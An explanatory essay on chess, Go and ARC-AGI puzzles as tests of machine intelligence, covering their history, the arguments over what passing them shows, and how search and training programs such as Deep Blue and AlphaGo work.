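# Chess, Go and abstract-reasoning puzzles as tests of machine intelligence

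## What a threshold test is, and the two kinds compared here

Chess, Go and abstract-reasoning puzzles have each served as a public test of whether a machine is intelligent. For most of the second half of the twentieth century, people thought of chess as the test, and many supposed that a computer would have to be able to think to beat the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, in 2016. Critics answered that each machine could do only one thing. Some of them proposed a different kind of test, made of small puzzles that untrained people can solve and that a program's designers have never seen. The best-known collection is ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence), which has appeared in three versions since 2019. AI systems have now passed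 all three, but what passing either kind of test shows is still an open question.

### Thresholds and benchmarks

A threshold test is a task that people say in advance would be a sign of intelligence if a machine completed it. It needs a mark that a machine either reaches or misses, and a claim about what reaching the mark would mean. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, set the mark for chess in 1957, when he forecast that within ten years a computer would routinely beat the best player in the world. The computer scientist Ed Fredkin later offered $100,000 to the designers of the first program to beat the reigning champion under tournament conditions. *Computer Chess*, an article in the magazine Dr. Dobb's, describes both the forecast and the prize. The forecast came true three decades late, a few years after the article appeared.

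An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that developers use to compare this year's system with last year's. Unlike passing a threshold test, scoring well on a benchmark is not supposed to show that a machine can think. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, is typical. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several models now score above 90 on it. Nobody took these scores to mean that a thinking machine had arrived, and the makers of the leading models have mostly responded by leaving MMLU out of their reports and switching to harder exams.

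The same activity can serve as both a benchmark and a threshold test. Tournament chess gives every player a numerical rating, so programs' progress could be measured long before any of them could challenge a champion. The article in Dr. Dobb's plotted the ratings of the best programs, which had risen by about 40 points a year, against those of the best people, which had risen by about two. When it extended both lines, they crossed at 1997. The article also guessed, wrongly, that custom hardware would bring the date forward to 1994. The programs' rising ratings were effectively a benchmark, and the crossing was the threshold.

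*On the Measure of Intelligence* (François Chollet, 2019), which introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles, distinguishes contests against opponents, the usual way to evaluate a chess program, from benchmarks, where a system answers set questions and receives a score. ARC-AGI is a benchmark by that division, but it also became a threshold test once there was a prize with a pass mark. In its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* rules, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, asks entrants to score 85% on a set of puzzles it keeps private.

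### A game and a puzzle

In chess, two players take turns moving pieces on a board of 64 squares, and each tries to trap the other's king. Both know all the rules and see the whole board, and there is no luck. In Go, the players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. Go is simpler to explain than chess but has far more possible positions. The rules of each game stay the same from match to match, so what a player or program learns in one match applies in all the others.

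In an ARC puzzle, unlike in chess or Go, the solver has to work out the rule from examples. These are usually about three pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after". In one of Chollet's examples, every "before" grid contains a red shape and a blue shape that are apart, and in every "after" grid the red shape has slid over to touch the blue one. The solver then gets a new "before" grid and must draw the "after" grid, choosing its height and width and getting every square right. The next puzzle has a different rule, perhaps about symmetry or counting, and solving the first doesn't help much with it.

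The third version replaces the pairs of grids used in the first two with small turn-based games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that presents it, explains that the player is never told the objective. The player has to press the controls, watch what happens and work out what counts as winning. This version still belongs with the puzzles because the main task is still to find the rule.

The two kinds of test also set their thresholds at different levels of human ability. The chess threshold was the best player alive, who had decades of practice, while the puzzles compare machines with ordinary people. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, at least two members of the general public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task without training. Nearly everyone would fail the chess test, but a machine that fails the puzzles lacks an ability ordinary people have. This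 is a large part of why the puzzles impressed people as a test.

### When machines passed

| Test | Put forward | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1950, in a paper by Claude Shannon | 1997: Deep Blue beat Kasparov |
| Go | No single date | 2016: AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | December 2024: first high score, by OpenAI's o3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | By July 2026: above 90% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026: 99.9% |

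Some of these entries simplify the history. Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed chess as a problem worth giving to a computer, and the forecasts and prizes that turned it into a threshold came later. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 using software that preserved its internal reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* records a score of 62.7% for the same model with the plainer software that the foundation uses to compare all models on the same terms. In the ARC-AGI-2 competition, where entries run under tight limits on computing, no team cleared the 85% mark until the 2026 round. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams cleared it that year and that the winner scored 91.25%.

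The intervals in the table shrink from 47 years to under six months, but they don't measure the tests' difficulty. Computers could barely play chess in 1950, while ARC-AGI-3 appeared when several companies already had powerful general-purpose models and were improving them every few weeks.

Passing a test and exhausting it are different events. A test is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, put a number on this. They take the best score on a benchmark, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, and divide the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce on a test of that size:

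*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

The saturation index is then exp(−*R*²). It equals 1 when the top five systems score the same and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. To count as saturated, a benchmark needs scores close to the ceiling as well as a high index, since five systems can also score the same because all of them are stuck at a lower level. Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to be conclusive.

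Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI as one of the benchmarks that had not saturated, but its first version has since done so. By November 2026, ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on ARC Prize's leaderboard had scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which makes *R* zero and the index 1. The same ten scored between 89.2% and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so the second version still separated them slightly, although all were above 85%. Chess stopped being useful as a threshold test in 1997, but it can never saturate in this way because a contest has no maximum score, and a program that beats every human can still lose to another program.

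### Search, training and the models that use them

Nearly everything these machines do comes down to search, training or some mixture of them.

Search means trying out many possible moves, plans or programs and keeping the best. This is difficult because the possibilities multiply so fast. The Computer History Museum, in its account of early game programs, says a chess player has 38 choices at a turn. Looking four turns ahead then means examining about two million lines of play, and looking eight turns ahead means examining more than four trillion. Shannon estimated the number of possible games at 1 followed by 120 zeros. No program can search to the end, so it stops somewhere and applies an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without playing it out. A crude one might count the pieces each side has left.

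Training can produce such rules, and much else, without anyone writing them by hand. It usually involves a neural network, a program made of many simple arithmetical units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. The network receives an example and produces an output, and a procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between that output and the desired one. This cycle repeats, often many millions of times, until the network handles the examples well and, with luck, others like them. Deep Blue relied on search, while AlphaGo combined search with trained networks.

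A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It can answer questions, write programs and attempt ARC puzzles, whose coloured grids are easy to write out as rows of digits. A reasoning model is a language model further trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, and ARC Prize (2025), reviewing that year's competition, ranked their arrival alongside the invention of language models in importance. They matter here because nobody built them specifically for puzzles. The models at the top of the ARC leaderboard also draft contracts and repair software, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess.

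### Skill and general ability

Skill is how well a system does a given task, however it came to do it. General ability is what lets a system become good at tasks that are new to it. In people the two go together closely enough that we seldom separate them. No one is born knowing chess, as Chollet points out, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and presumably could have learned many other things the same way. We therefore infer a person's general ability from their skill, usually correctly.

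A machine can answer a question from an intelligence test correctly without having any intelligence. Suppose an engineer works out the answer and writes a program that produces it. The only intelligence involved was the engineer's, and Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper on which someone writes down a proof. Training can also produce skill without intelligence. Given enough examples of one task, a system can reach almost any level of skill at it and remain useless at everything else. Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill in either way, with built-in knowledge or with data.

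### The argument for preferring puzzles

Put together, these points make an argument that has shaped much of the discussion of AI since AlphaGo. Its premises are:

1. People thought that expert play at chess or Go required general intelligence.
2. Machines reached expert play by search and training confined to the game.
3. So expert play by a machine shows little general intelligence.
4. Search and training of that confined kind cannot solve new abstract problems.
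5. So new abstract problems are the better test.

The first premise is historical and well supported. Chollet writes that in the 1970s many people took chess to involve "the entire scope of rational human thought". The second concerns how the programs worked. The third follows from them only with the distinction between skill and ability, and a defender of the games can still dispute it, for instance by arguing that a system that teaches itself Go from nothing has done some real learning.

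The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is a prediction about what engineers will manage to do, although it sounds like a truth about abstract problems. Chollet designed ARC to make it true. Each puzzle has its own rule, developers never see the test puzzles, and he chose tasks that he thought would be hard to produce in bulk for practice. Whether those precautions worked is an empirical question. If someone can produce a hundred thousand puzzles in the same style and train a network on them, the puzzles start to look like another game that a machine can practise in bulk.

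The fifth premise claims less than it may seem to. A better test need not be a sufficient one, and the people who run ARC-AGI have been careful about this. They define artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and ARC Prize said from the launch of the third version that a top score would not prove a machine had it. That is a reasonable caution, but it has a limit. If failing a test is evidence that a machine lacks general ability, then passing it has to be some evidence that the machine has it; the laws of probability do not allow a test to count in one direction only. How much a pass counts depends on a ratio:

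P(pass, given general ability) / P(pass, given none)

The complaint about chess is that a machine with almost no general ability turned out to have a high chance of winning, so a win was weak evidence of general ability. The fourth premise is that such a machine has almost no chance of passing the puzzle tests. Anyone who accepts that premise has to treat the scores from 2024 to 2026 as strong evidence of general ability in machines. Rejecting that conclusion means giving up the premise, and with it the main reason for preferring the puzzles to chess.

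## The case for chess and Go as tests of machine intelligence

Several founders of computing proposed chess as a test of machine intelligence in the 1940s and 1950s, before any machine could play it properly. Some hoped a chess machine would settle whether machines could think, while others mainly wanted a manageable problem that would help them learn how to build thinking machines. Chess could serve the second purpose even if winning at it proved nothing about a machine's intelligence.

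### Turing, Shannon and Simon

In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Ensmenger (2011) traces the modern idea to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1946 gave a chess-playing computer as an example of a thinking machine. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing explained that chess was attractive partly because a machine needs little contact with the outside world to play it. The machine only has to recognise positions on a board and announce its moves. Turing thought learning a human language would be more impressive, but it seemed to depend too much on senses and movement.

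Chess has a modest place in Turing's most famous paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed judging a machine by whether its typed conversation could pass for a person's. One of the paper's sample questions is a chess problem with two kings and a rook, which the machine solves after a 15-second pause. The others ask for a sonnet and a sum. At the end of the paper, Turing considered whether work on machine intelligence should start with an abstract activity such as chess or with teaching a machine to understand English, and recommended trying both.

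Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) gave four reasons for starting with chess. Its rules and goal are exact. It is neither trivial nor too difficult. It suits a digital computer because a program can store a position as 64 small numbers, each showing whether a square is empty or which of the twelve kinds of piece it holds. Finally, people generally believe that playing well takes thinking, so a successful machine would "force us either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow what we mean by thinking. Many people narrowed their definition after Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

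Shannon thought the question of how to program a computer to play chess was "perhaps of no practical importance" in itself, but he wanted work on it to help solve other problems, such as routing telephone calls, translating languages, making decisions in simplified military operations, and orchestrating a melody. In these problems, as in chess, the machine works on things other than numbers, uses general principles and trial and error instead of a fixed calculation, and produces answers that are better or worse, not simply right or wrong. Very few programs at the time did anything like that.

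Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, made the boldest claim for chess in a 1958 paper. They called it the intellectual game par excellence and argued that it is too complex for either player to understand completely, but that each can analyse it well enough to hope to outthink the other. They wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

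One argument for their claim is that no machine can examine every possible game, so a machine that beats strong players must have some way of judging positions and choosing what to consider. People do this with abilities they also use outside chess, so a machine that did it the same way would have abilities useful outside chess too. Ensmenger points out that Newell and Simon cared whether the machine worked the way people do. They wanted it to find good moves for the right reasons, and they valued chess programs as attempts to simulate human thought.

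A machine that cannot examine every possible line of play can still examine far more than a person does. Shannon wrote in 1950 that programmers need not design a chess strategy "in our own image", and that a computer, being fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns, should rely more on brute calculation than people do. If such a program could beat the best players, its wins would not show that it had the abilities people use.

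### The fruit fly of AI

Alexander Kronrod, a Soviet mathematician, ran chess programs on a computer at a physics institute in Moscow. When the physicists complained about the computer time he used, Kronrod defended this use by calling chess the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, did much to spread the comparison. In *Chess as the Drosophila of AI*, McCarthy (1990) credits Kronrod with the phrase and places it in about 1966, during a year-long match by telegraph between the institute and Stanford University. Ensmenger dates it to 1965.

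A model organism is a species that biologists study to learn about other species. Fruit flies are cheap to keep, produce a new generation in under two weeks and have only four pairs of chromosomes. Early in the twentieth century, Thomas Hunt Morgan used them to show that chromosomes carry genes, which is true of people as well as flies. If chess is to AI what the fly was to genetics, then what matters is what researchers learn from it that also holds elsewhere, not whether a program beats the world champion.

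Results from flies carry over to people because both species inherited the same machinery from a common ancestor. Chess programs and human minds have no such shared origin, so the argument for chess still requires evidence, method by method, that what works in chess works on other problems. The article in Dr. Dobb's, published three years before Deep Blue won, predicted that the winning methods would help with building a machine for Go or checkers, but not with robotics or with expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge. McCarthy himself later complained about the direction of chess research.

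### Ratings and measurable progress

Numerical ratings gave chess an advantage that almost no other problem in AI could match. By the 1960s the United States Chess Federation had adopted a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. In the form now in common use, a player's expected score per game is

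*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

where *D* is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Suppose a program rated 2,200 plays ten games against a person rated 2,400. Here *D* is 200, so *E* is 1 / (1 + 3.16), or about 0.24, and the program should score about 2.4 points out of ten. If it scores 4, it has done better than its rating implied, and its rating goes up by the surplus multiplied by a constant that the federation chooses. With a constant of 20, the increase is 20 × (4 − 2.4) = 32 points, and the new rating is 2,232.

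| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 40 | 56% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The best programs had been gaining 40 points a year. According to the formula, a program improving at that rate would score 56% against its own version from the year before and 91% against the version from ten years before. Researchers could use tournament results to measure a program's progress and its remaining distance from the champion, without having to decide whether the new version played more intelligently.

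However, a rating records only results. A faster computer can raise it just as much as a new idea about planning. A rating also requires a reasonable number of games, and the machine that beat Kasparov never had one because, as Ensmenger notes, IBM dismantled it after six games. The scale was still valuable. Dr. Dobb's contrasted chess with speech, robotics and common-sense reasoning, where researchers would first have to invent such a scale.

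### What people predicted

The ratings also produced the best forecast. The straight lines that met at 1997 on the graph in Dr. Dobb's were right to the year, while people who reasoned from their ideas about thinking were often wrong by decades. Simon's ten-year forecast, which he and Newell published in 1958, is an example. When the Dr. Dobb's writer asked him about it, Simon seemed embarrassed but stood by it. He said he had expected many more AI researchers to take up the problem, and had meant ten years of work on that scale. This defence is hard to test because he had not stated that condition in the forecast.

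McCarthy made a similar mistake in 1968, when he told David Levy, the Scottish champion, that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy bet him £500 that it would not, and three other computer scientists took shares in McCarthy's side. Levy, whose rating was 2,440, won the bet comfortably because the best program of 1978 was still much weaker than he was. He lost to a program called Deep Thought in 1989.

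In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. This prediction is close to the inference that made chess a threshold test. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, refuted it, though Hofstadter had already changed his mind by then. The chess threshold did at least make a widespread belief about thinking specific enough to be proved wrong.

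The next famous forecast erred in the other direction. Less than three months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years, or even longer, for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took 19. Hut based his forecast on his belief that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing Go program after a few months of practice. The weakness of the programs in 1997 was poor evidence of how fast they would improve.

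### Why Go came next

Some researchers wanted to move to Go before computers had beaten the best human chess players. *ComputerChess History*, which contains the front matter of a book on the strongest chess programs of its day, describes chess as "steadily yielding to the onslaught of technology" and expresses the hope that Go would serve AI research as the fruit fly had served genetics, which chess had failed to do.

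Go looked suitable because the methods that worked in chess worked badly on it. A player has about 250 legal moves at a typical turn, more than six times as many as in chess. Judging a position is also harder. Counting pieces helps little, because all Go stones are alike and the value of each depends on where other stones are, sometimes on the far side of the board. Strong players often say that a move looks right without being able to explain why. Many people therefore expected a winning Go program to need something more like human judgement, and Ensmenger found researchers hoping that work on Go would produce theories that applied more widely. When he wrote, the best programs still played only as well as a good amateur.

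The case for Go applied the 1958 reasoning about chess to a harder game. Supporters again assumed that calculation alone could not win and concluded that a winning program would need more general abilities. They were partly right, since AlphaGo depended on trained networks as well as search.

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy who co-founded DeepMind, made a different argument, describing games as an ideal place to develop and test learning methods that the company meant to use on real problems. A game gives a program a score to improve and as many practice matches as its makers can run, and playing badly harms no one. People also designed the games for entertainment, so researchers cannot be accused of inventing a task to suit their method. If a single method can learn many games with little built-in knowledge of them, that is some evidence that it can learn things other than games.

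The evidence in this argument is about the learning method, and a player trained with it can still be as narrow as Deep Blue. In 2015 DeepMind reported that one learning program had learned 49 Atari video games with the same settings, but it started from scratch on each. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, later learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, also with separate training for each game.

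DeepMind's claim is easier to check than Simon's, because researchers can apply the method outside games and see whether it still works. It sometimes does. In 2022 DeepMind used AlphaZero's method to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers used in much of computing. Its researchers first turned the search for a procedure into a game with exact rules and an automatic score. This result supports games as a way to test methods, especially methods for problems that people can put into the form of a game.

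### Why chess won out over other games

Checkers, Nim and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, as chess does, and AI researchers tried all of them. Ensmenger argues that researchers favored chess over these games largely because of the culture around it. Europeans and Americans had long treated chess as the highest intellectual achievement, whereas few people outside Asia played Go. Turing and Shannon were keen amateur chess players. Computer companies liked to hire chess players as programmers, so many people in the industry already knew the game and took skill at it as a sign of intelligence.

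Chess players had also built much of what an experimental science needs. Their notation recorded every move in a few letters and numbers, which gave programmers a large stock of past games, standard openings and solved endings to test programs on. Tournaments supplied opponents, referees, rules for settling disputes, and publicity. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the mid-1960s, AI researchers arranged for him to play one called MacHack, and he lost. Matches between American and Soviet programs drew on Cold War rivalry. In the 1970s, when a critical report commissioned in Britain led to cuts in AI funding, it was useful to be able to show a program that won more games every year.

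The tournaments then influenced how people wrote the programs. Shannon had described exhaustive programs, which examine every move to a fixed depth, and selective programs, which pick out promising moves and follow those further, as strong players do. He preferred selective programs and expected an exhaustive one to be "both slow and a weak player". But exhaustive programs were easy to write, kept working despite programming mistakes, and played better on every new computer. After one called Chess 4.0 won the main American computer championship in the early 1970s, programmers almost entirely gave up on selective programs. Teams that competed every year had little reason to spend five years on a method that might teach them more about thinking.

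Ensmenger sees the same pattern in genetics. Flies were convenient for studying how parents pass traits to their offspring, so research on inheritance flourished while the study of how embryos develop fell behind. He thinks chess likewise drew AI towards deep search and away from methods with wider uses.

His evidence is good for chess programming, where selective programs existed and their developers dropped them. It is weaker for AI as a whole. We can't show that chess held the field back without knowing what the same researchers would have achieved without it, and many others spent those decades on language, vision and expert systems. Simon blamed the delay in his forecast on how few AI researchers had taken up chess, which also counts against the claim. Deep search prevailed because it kept beating selective programs, not only from habit.

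### Who decides where the threshold is

If Ensmenger is right about why people chose chess, the threshold of beating the world champion was partly an accident of culture. Chess can still be a good test, because people can learn from a test they chose for poor reasons, but the exact threshold deserves less weight than it got. Shannon's and Simon's arguments don't imply that thinking begins at the world champion's level. Ordinary club players have to think too, so if good play requires thought, a machine's ability to beat them should already be some evidence that it thinks.

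Machines reached the level of a decent amateur with little public attention. In 1967 MacHack became the first program to beat a person in an official tournament. By the early 1990s, according to Dr. Dobb's, programs that sold for $20 to $40 approached the strength of a master on a home computer. Beating the champion became the test because chess already had a champion, and because a title match gave sponsors and newspapers an event with a definite winner. If the test had been to beat a decent amateur, the main argument over what a machine's victory meant could have taken place some twenty or thirty years before Deep Blue.

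## How computers came to beat the best players

The $20 chess programs of the early 1990s and the machine that beat Kasparov used the same basic method. They searched a game tree, a diagram of every way the game could continue from the current position. The tree has a branch for each legal move, then branches from each resulting position for each legal reply, and so on until every game ends.

If each position offers *b* moves and a game lasts *d* moves, counting each player's moves separately, the tree contains about *b*^*d* different games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives rough averages for chess and Go. In chess, *b* is about 35 and *d* is about 80, and 35^80 has 124 digits. In Go, *b* is about 250 and *d* is about 150, and 250^150 has 360 digits.

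Many of these games pass through the same positions, because players can often make the same moves in a different order. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, estimates that chess has only 10^47 possible positions. At a billion positions a second, a computer would still need more than 10^30 years to examine them all. Every program described below therefore examines only a tiny part of the tree. The programs differ mainly in how they choose that part and how they judge the positions where they stop.

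### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Suppose a program looks two moves ahead, at its own move and the opponent's reply. It can play A, B or C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The evaluation function scores the nine resulting positions, with higher scores being better for the program.

| Program's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
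| B | 6 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

The highest score, 9, follows move B, but a competent opponent would answer B with the second reply and leave the program with 1. If the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program, A is worth 3, B is worth 1 and C is worth 2, so the program should play A. This rule is called minimax. In a deeper tree the program applies it repeatedly, working back from the last positions it examined:

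*v*(*s*) = max *v*(*s*′) when the program is to move

*v*(*s*) = min *v*(*s*′) when the opponent is to move

Here *v*(*s*) is the value of position *s*, and *s*′ stands for each position that one move can reach from it. If the search reached the end of every game, the bottom scores would be actual results and the program would play perfectly. In practice they are estimates, and some are bad. A program that stops just after its queen has taken a pawn will count the pawn as a gain, even if the opponent is about to take the queen. Chess programs therefore keep searching past their normal depth until the position is quiet, with no captures or checks to resolve.

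Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move as minimax while scoring fewer positions. In the example, the program scores all three replies to A and finds that A is worth 3. It then turns to B, where the first reply scores 6 and the second scores 1. B cannot be worth more than 1, so the program skips the third reply. The first reply to C scores 2, which is worse than 3, so the program skips the other two. In total, it scores six positions instead of nine.

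The saving depends on the order in which the program considers the moves. If it had started with B, then tried C and then A, each move would have turned out better than the last and it would have had to score all nine positions. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed in 1975 that with the best possible order and an even depth *d*, the number of positions to score falls from *b*^*d* to

2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1

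In the example this comes to five. For a chess search eight moves deep, it is about 3 million positions instead of 2.25 trillion. A program with perfect ordering could look almost twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation. The best order isn't known in advance, so programs have to guess it. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe how Stockfish, a leading chess program, runs a shallow search first and uses the results to order the moves for a deeper one.

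### Deep Blue

Deep Blue's designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, described the machine in a 2002 paper. It ran an alpha-beta search on 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips made for chess. The processors handled the top of the tree and passed positions lower down to the chips, each of which could generate moves, search a few levels further and score 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together the chips could in theory have examined about a billion positions a second. But alpha-beta is hard to divide among processors, because the results of one branch determine how much of the next needs searching. In its longer searches during the 1997 match, the machine averaged 126 million positions a second.

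The evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position, such as the pieces on the board, the safety of the king and the arrangement of the pawns. It multiplied each feature φ by a weight *w* and added up the results:

*v*(*s*) = *w*₁φ₁(*s*) + *w*₂φ₂(*s*) + …

The team chose most of the features and weights by hand. Grandmasters also prepared an opening library of about 4,000 positions. For openings outside the library, Deep Blue used a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games and favoured moves that had worked well for strong players. For endgames, it had tables giving the correct result for every position with five or fewer pieces.

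Kasparov, the world champion, beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. The team then designed a new chip with a richer evaluation function, and Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Its advantages were speed and a large amount of chess knowledge that people had put into it, and it had learned almost nothing for itself.

### Why this did not work for Go

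Even with perfect move ordering, an alpha-beta search eight moves deep in Go would have to score nearly 8 billion positions, about 2,600 times as many as in chess. Judging positions was a worse problem, and according to *Learning to Play*, no scientist managed to write rules that did it well.

Go programmers found that a program could judge a position without such rules by playing the game out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves. The share of these playouts that it wins is a rough estimate of how good the position is. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, uses the results to grow a tree of moves, spending more playouts on the moves that have done well so far. It brought Go programs to the level of strong amateurs, where they stayed until AlphaGo.

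### Training AlphaGo

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks to guide it. Given a position, the policy network assigns a probability to each legal move, and the value network predicts the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Silver and colleagues trained the networks in three stages.

The researchers began with 160,000 games played by strong players on an internet Go server, which supplied about 29 million positions. Training adjusted the policy network's weights to raise the probability it assigned to the move the player had chosen. On positions not used in training, the network's top-rated move matched the player's 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. They also trained a much cruder policy for playouts. It matched the player's move only 24.2% of the time but took 2 microseconds to choose one, while the full network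 took 3 milliseconds.

Next, a copy of the policy network played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games, training made the winners' moves more likely and the losers' moves less likely. The new network beat the original in more than 80% of games. It won 85% of its games without looking ahead against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for each move.

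The last stage was training the value network, and the first attempt failed. When the researchers trained it on whole human games, the network memorised who had won each one. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so memorising was easier than learning to judge positions. The average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the improved policy network play more than 30 million games against itself and took only one position from each. This time the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new positions, so what the network had learned also applied to positions it had not seen.

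### How AlphaGo chose a move

For each move, AlphaGo ran a large number of simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and descends the tree, choosing at each position *s* the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √(Σ*N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

The terms are:

- *Q*(*s*, *a*): the average result of the simulations that have gone through this move so far.
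- *P*(*s*, *a*): the probability that the policy network gave the move before the search tried it.
- *N*(*s*, *a*): the number of simulations that have tried the move.
- Σ*N*(*s*, *b*): the number of simulations that have tried any move from this position.
- *c*: a constant that sets how much the search explores, which was 5 in AlphaGo.

The first term favours moves that have done well. The rest is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates as probable but the search has rarely tried. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position. One move has a probability of 0.4, 79 visits and an average result of 0.10. Its bonus is 5 × 0.4 × 10 / 80 = 0.25, for a total of 0.35. Another has a probability of 0.1, nine visits and an average result of −0.05. Its bonus is 5 × 0.1 × 10 / 10 = 0.5, for a total of 0.45, so the next simulation tries this second move even though its average result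 is worse. Its bonus shrinks with each visit, so if it keeps doing badly, the search goes back to the first move.

When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo judges the position there in two ways. The value network gives a prediction *v*, and the crude policy plays the game to the end, giving a result *z*. The program combines them as

*V* = (1 − λ)*v* + λ*z*

with λ set to 0.5, and uses *V* to update the average of every move on the path. Versions of AlphaGo that relied on *v* or *z* alone lost at least 95% of their games to the version that used both. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. The highest average would be a less reliable guide, since a move with only a few visits can have a good average by luck.

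The researchers were surprised to find that the policy network trained only on human games guided the search better than the stronger network improved by self-play. They attribute this to people choosing a variety of promising moves, which gives the search more options to explore, whereas self-play had trained the other network to concentrate on a single best move.

### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional and the reigning European champion, 5–0 in a formal match. Fan Hui won two of their five informal games, which allowed much less thinking time, but both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count. AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, yet it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

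In March 2016 a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4–1. Its networks were larger and had trained for longer. Its value network had also learned from games that the full program, including its search, played against itself, not just from games between policy networks.

### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, the next program, started from random moves and trained without any human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also dropped the playouts and the hand-written input features, and merged the policy and value networks into one.

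The program learns by using its own search as a teacher. In each position of a self-play game it runs 1,600 simulations, which produce a set of move probabilities π based on how often the search visited each move. These are usually much better than the network's own first guesses, *p*. When the game ends, the program also has a result, *z*, to compare with the network's prediction, *v*. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

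(*z* − *v*)² − Σπ log *p*

together with a small penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large. The first term is small when the network predicted the result well. The second is smallest when its guesses match the conclusions of the search. With better guesses the next search goes further, which gives the network better conclusions to learn from.

The researchers ran this loop for three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and at the end of the run it beat that version 100–0. For comparison, the team trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. In a longer run of 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185. Without search, its network was rated 3,055, so much of the program's strength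 still came from looking ahead.

During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human openings and tactics, and later abandoned some of them for its own variations. It also learned some skills in a different order from people. For example, it learned ladders, which are long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn them early.

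The program started with a little built-in knowledge of Go. It had the exact rules and used them to work out the position after each imagined move. Its network had a structure suited to a grid. Because rotating or reflecting the board does not change the value of a Go position, its designers could use every position as eight training examples.

### One method for three games

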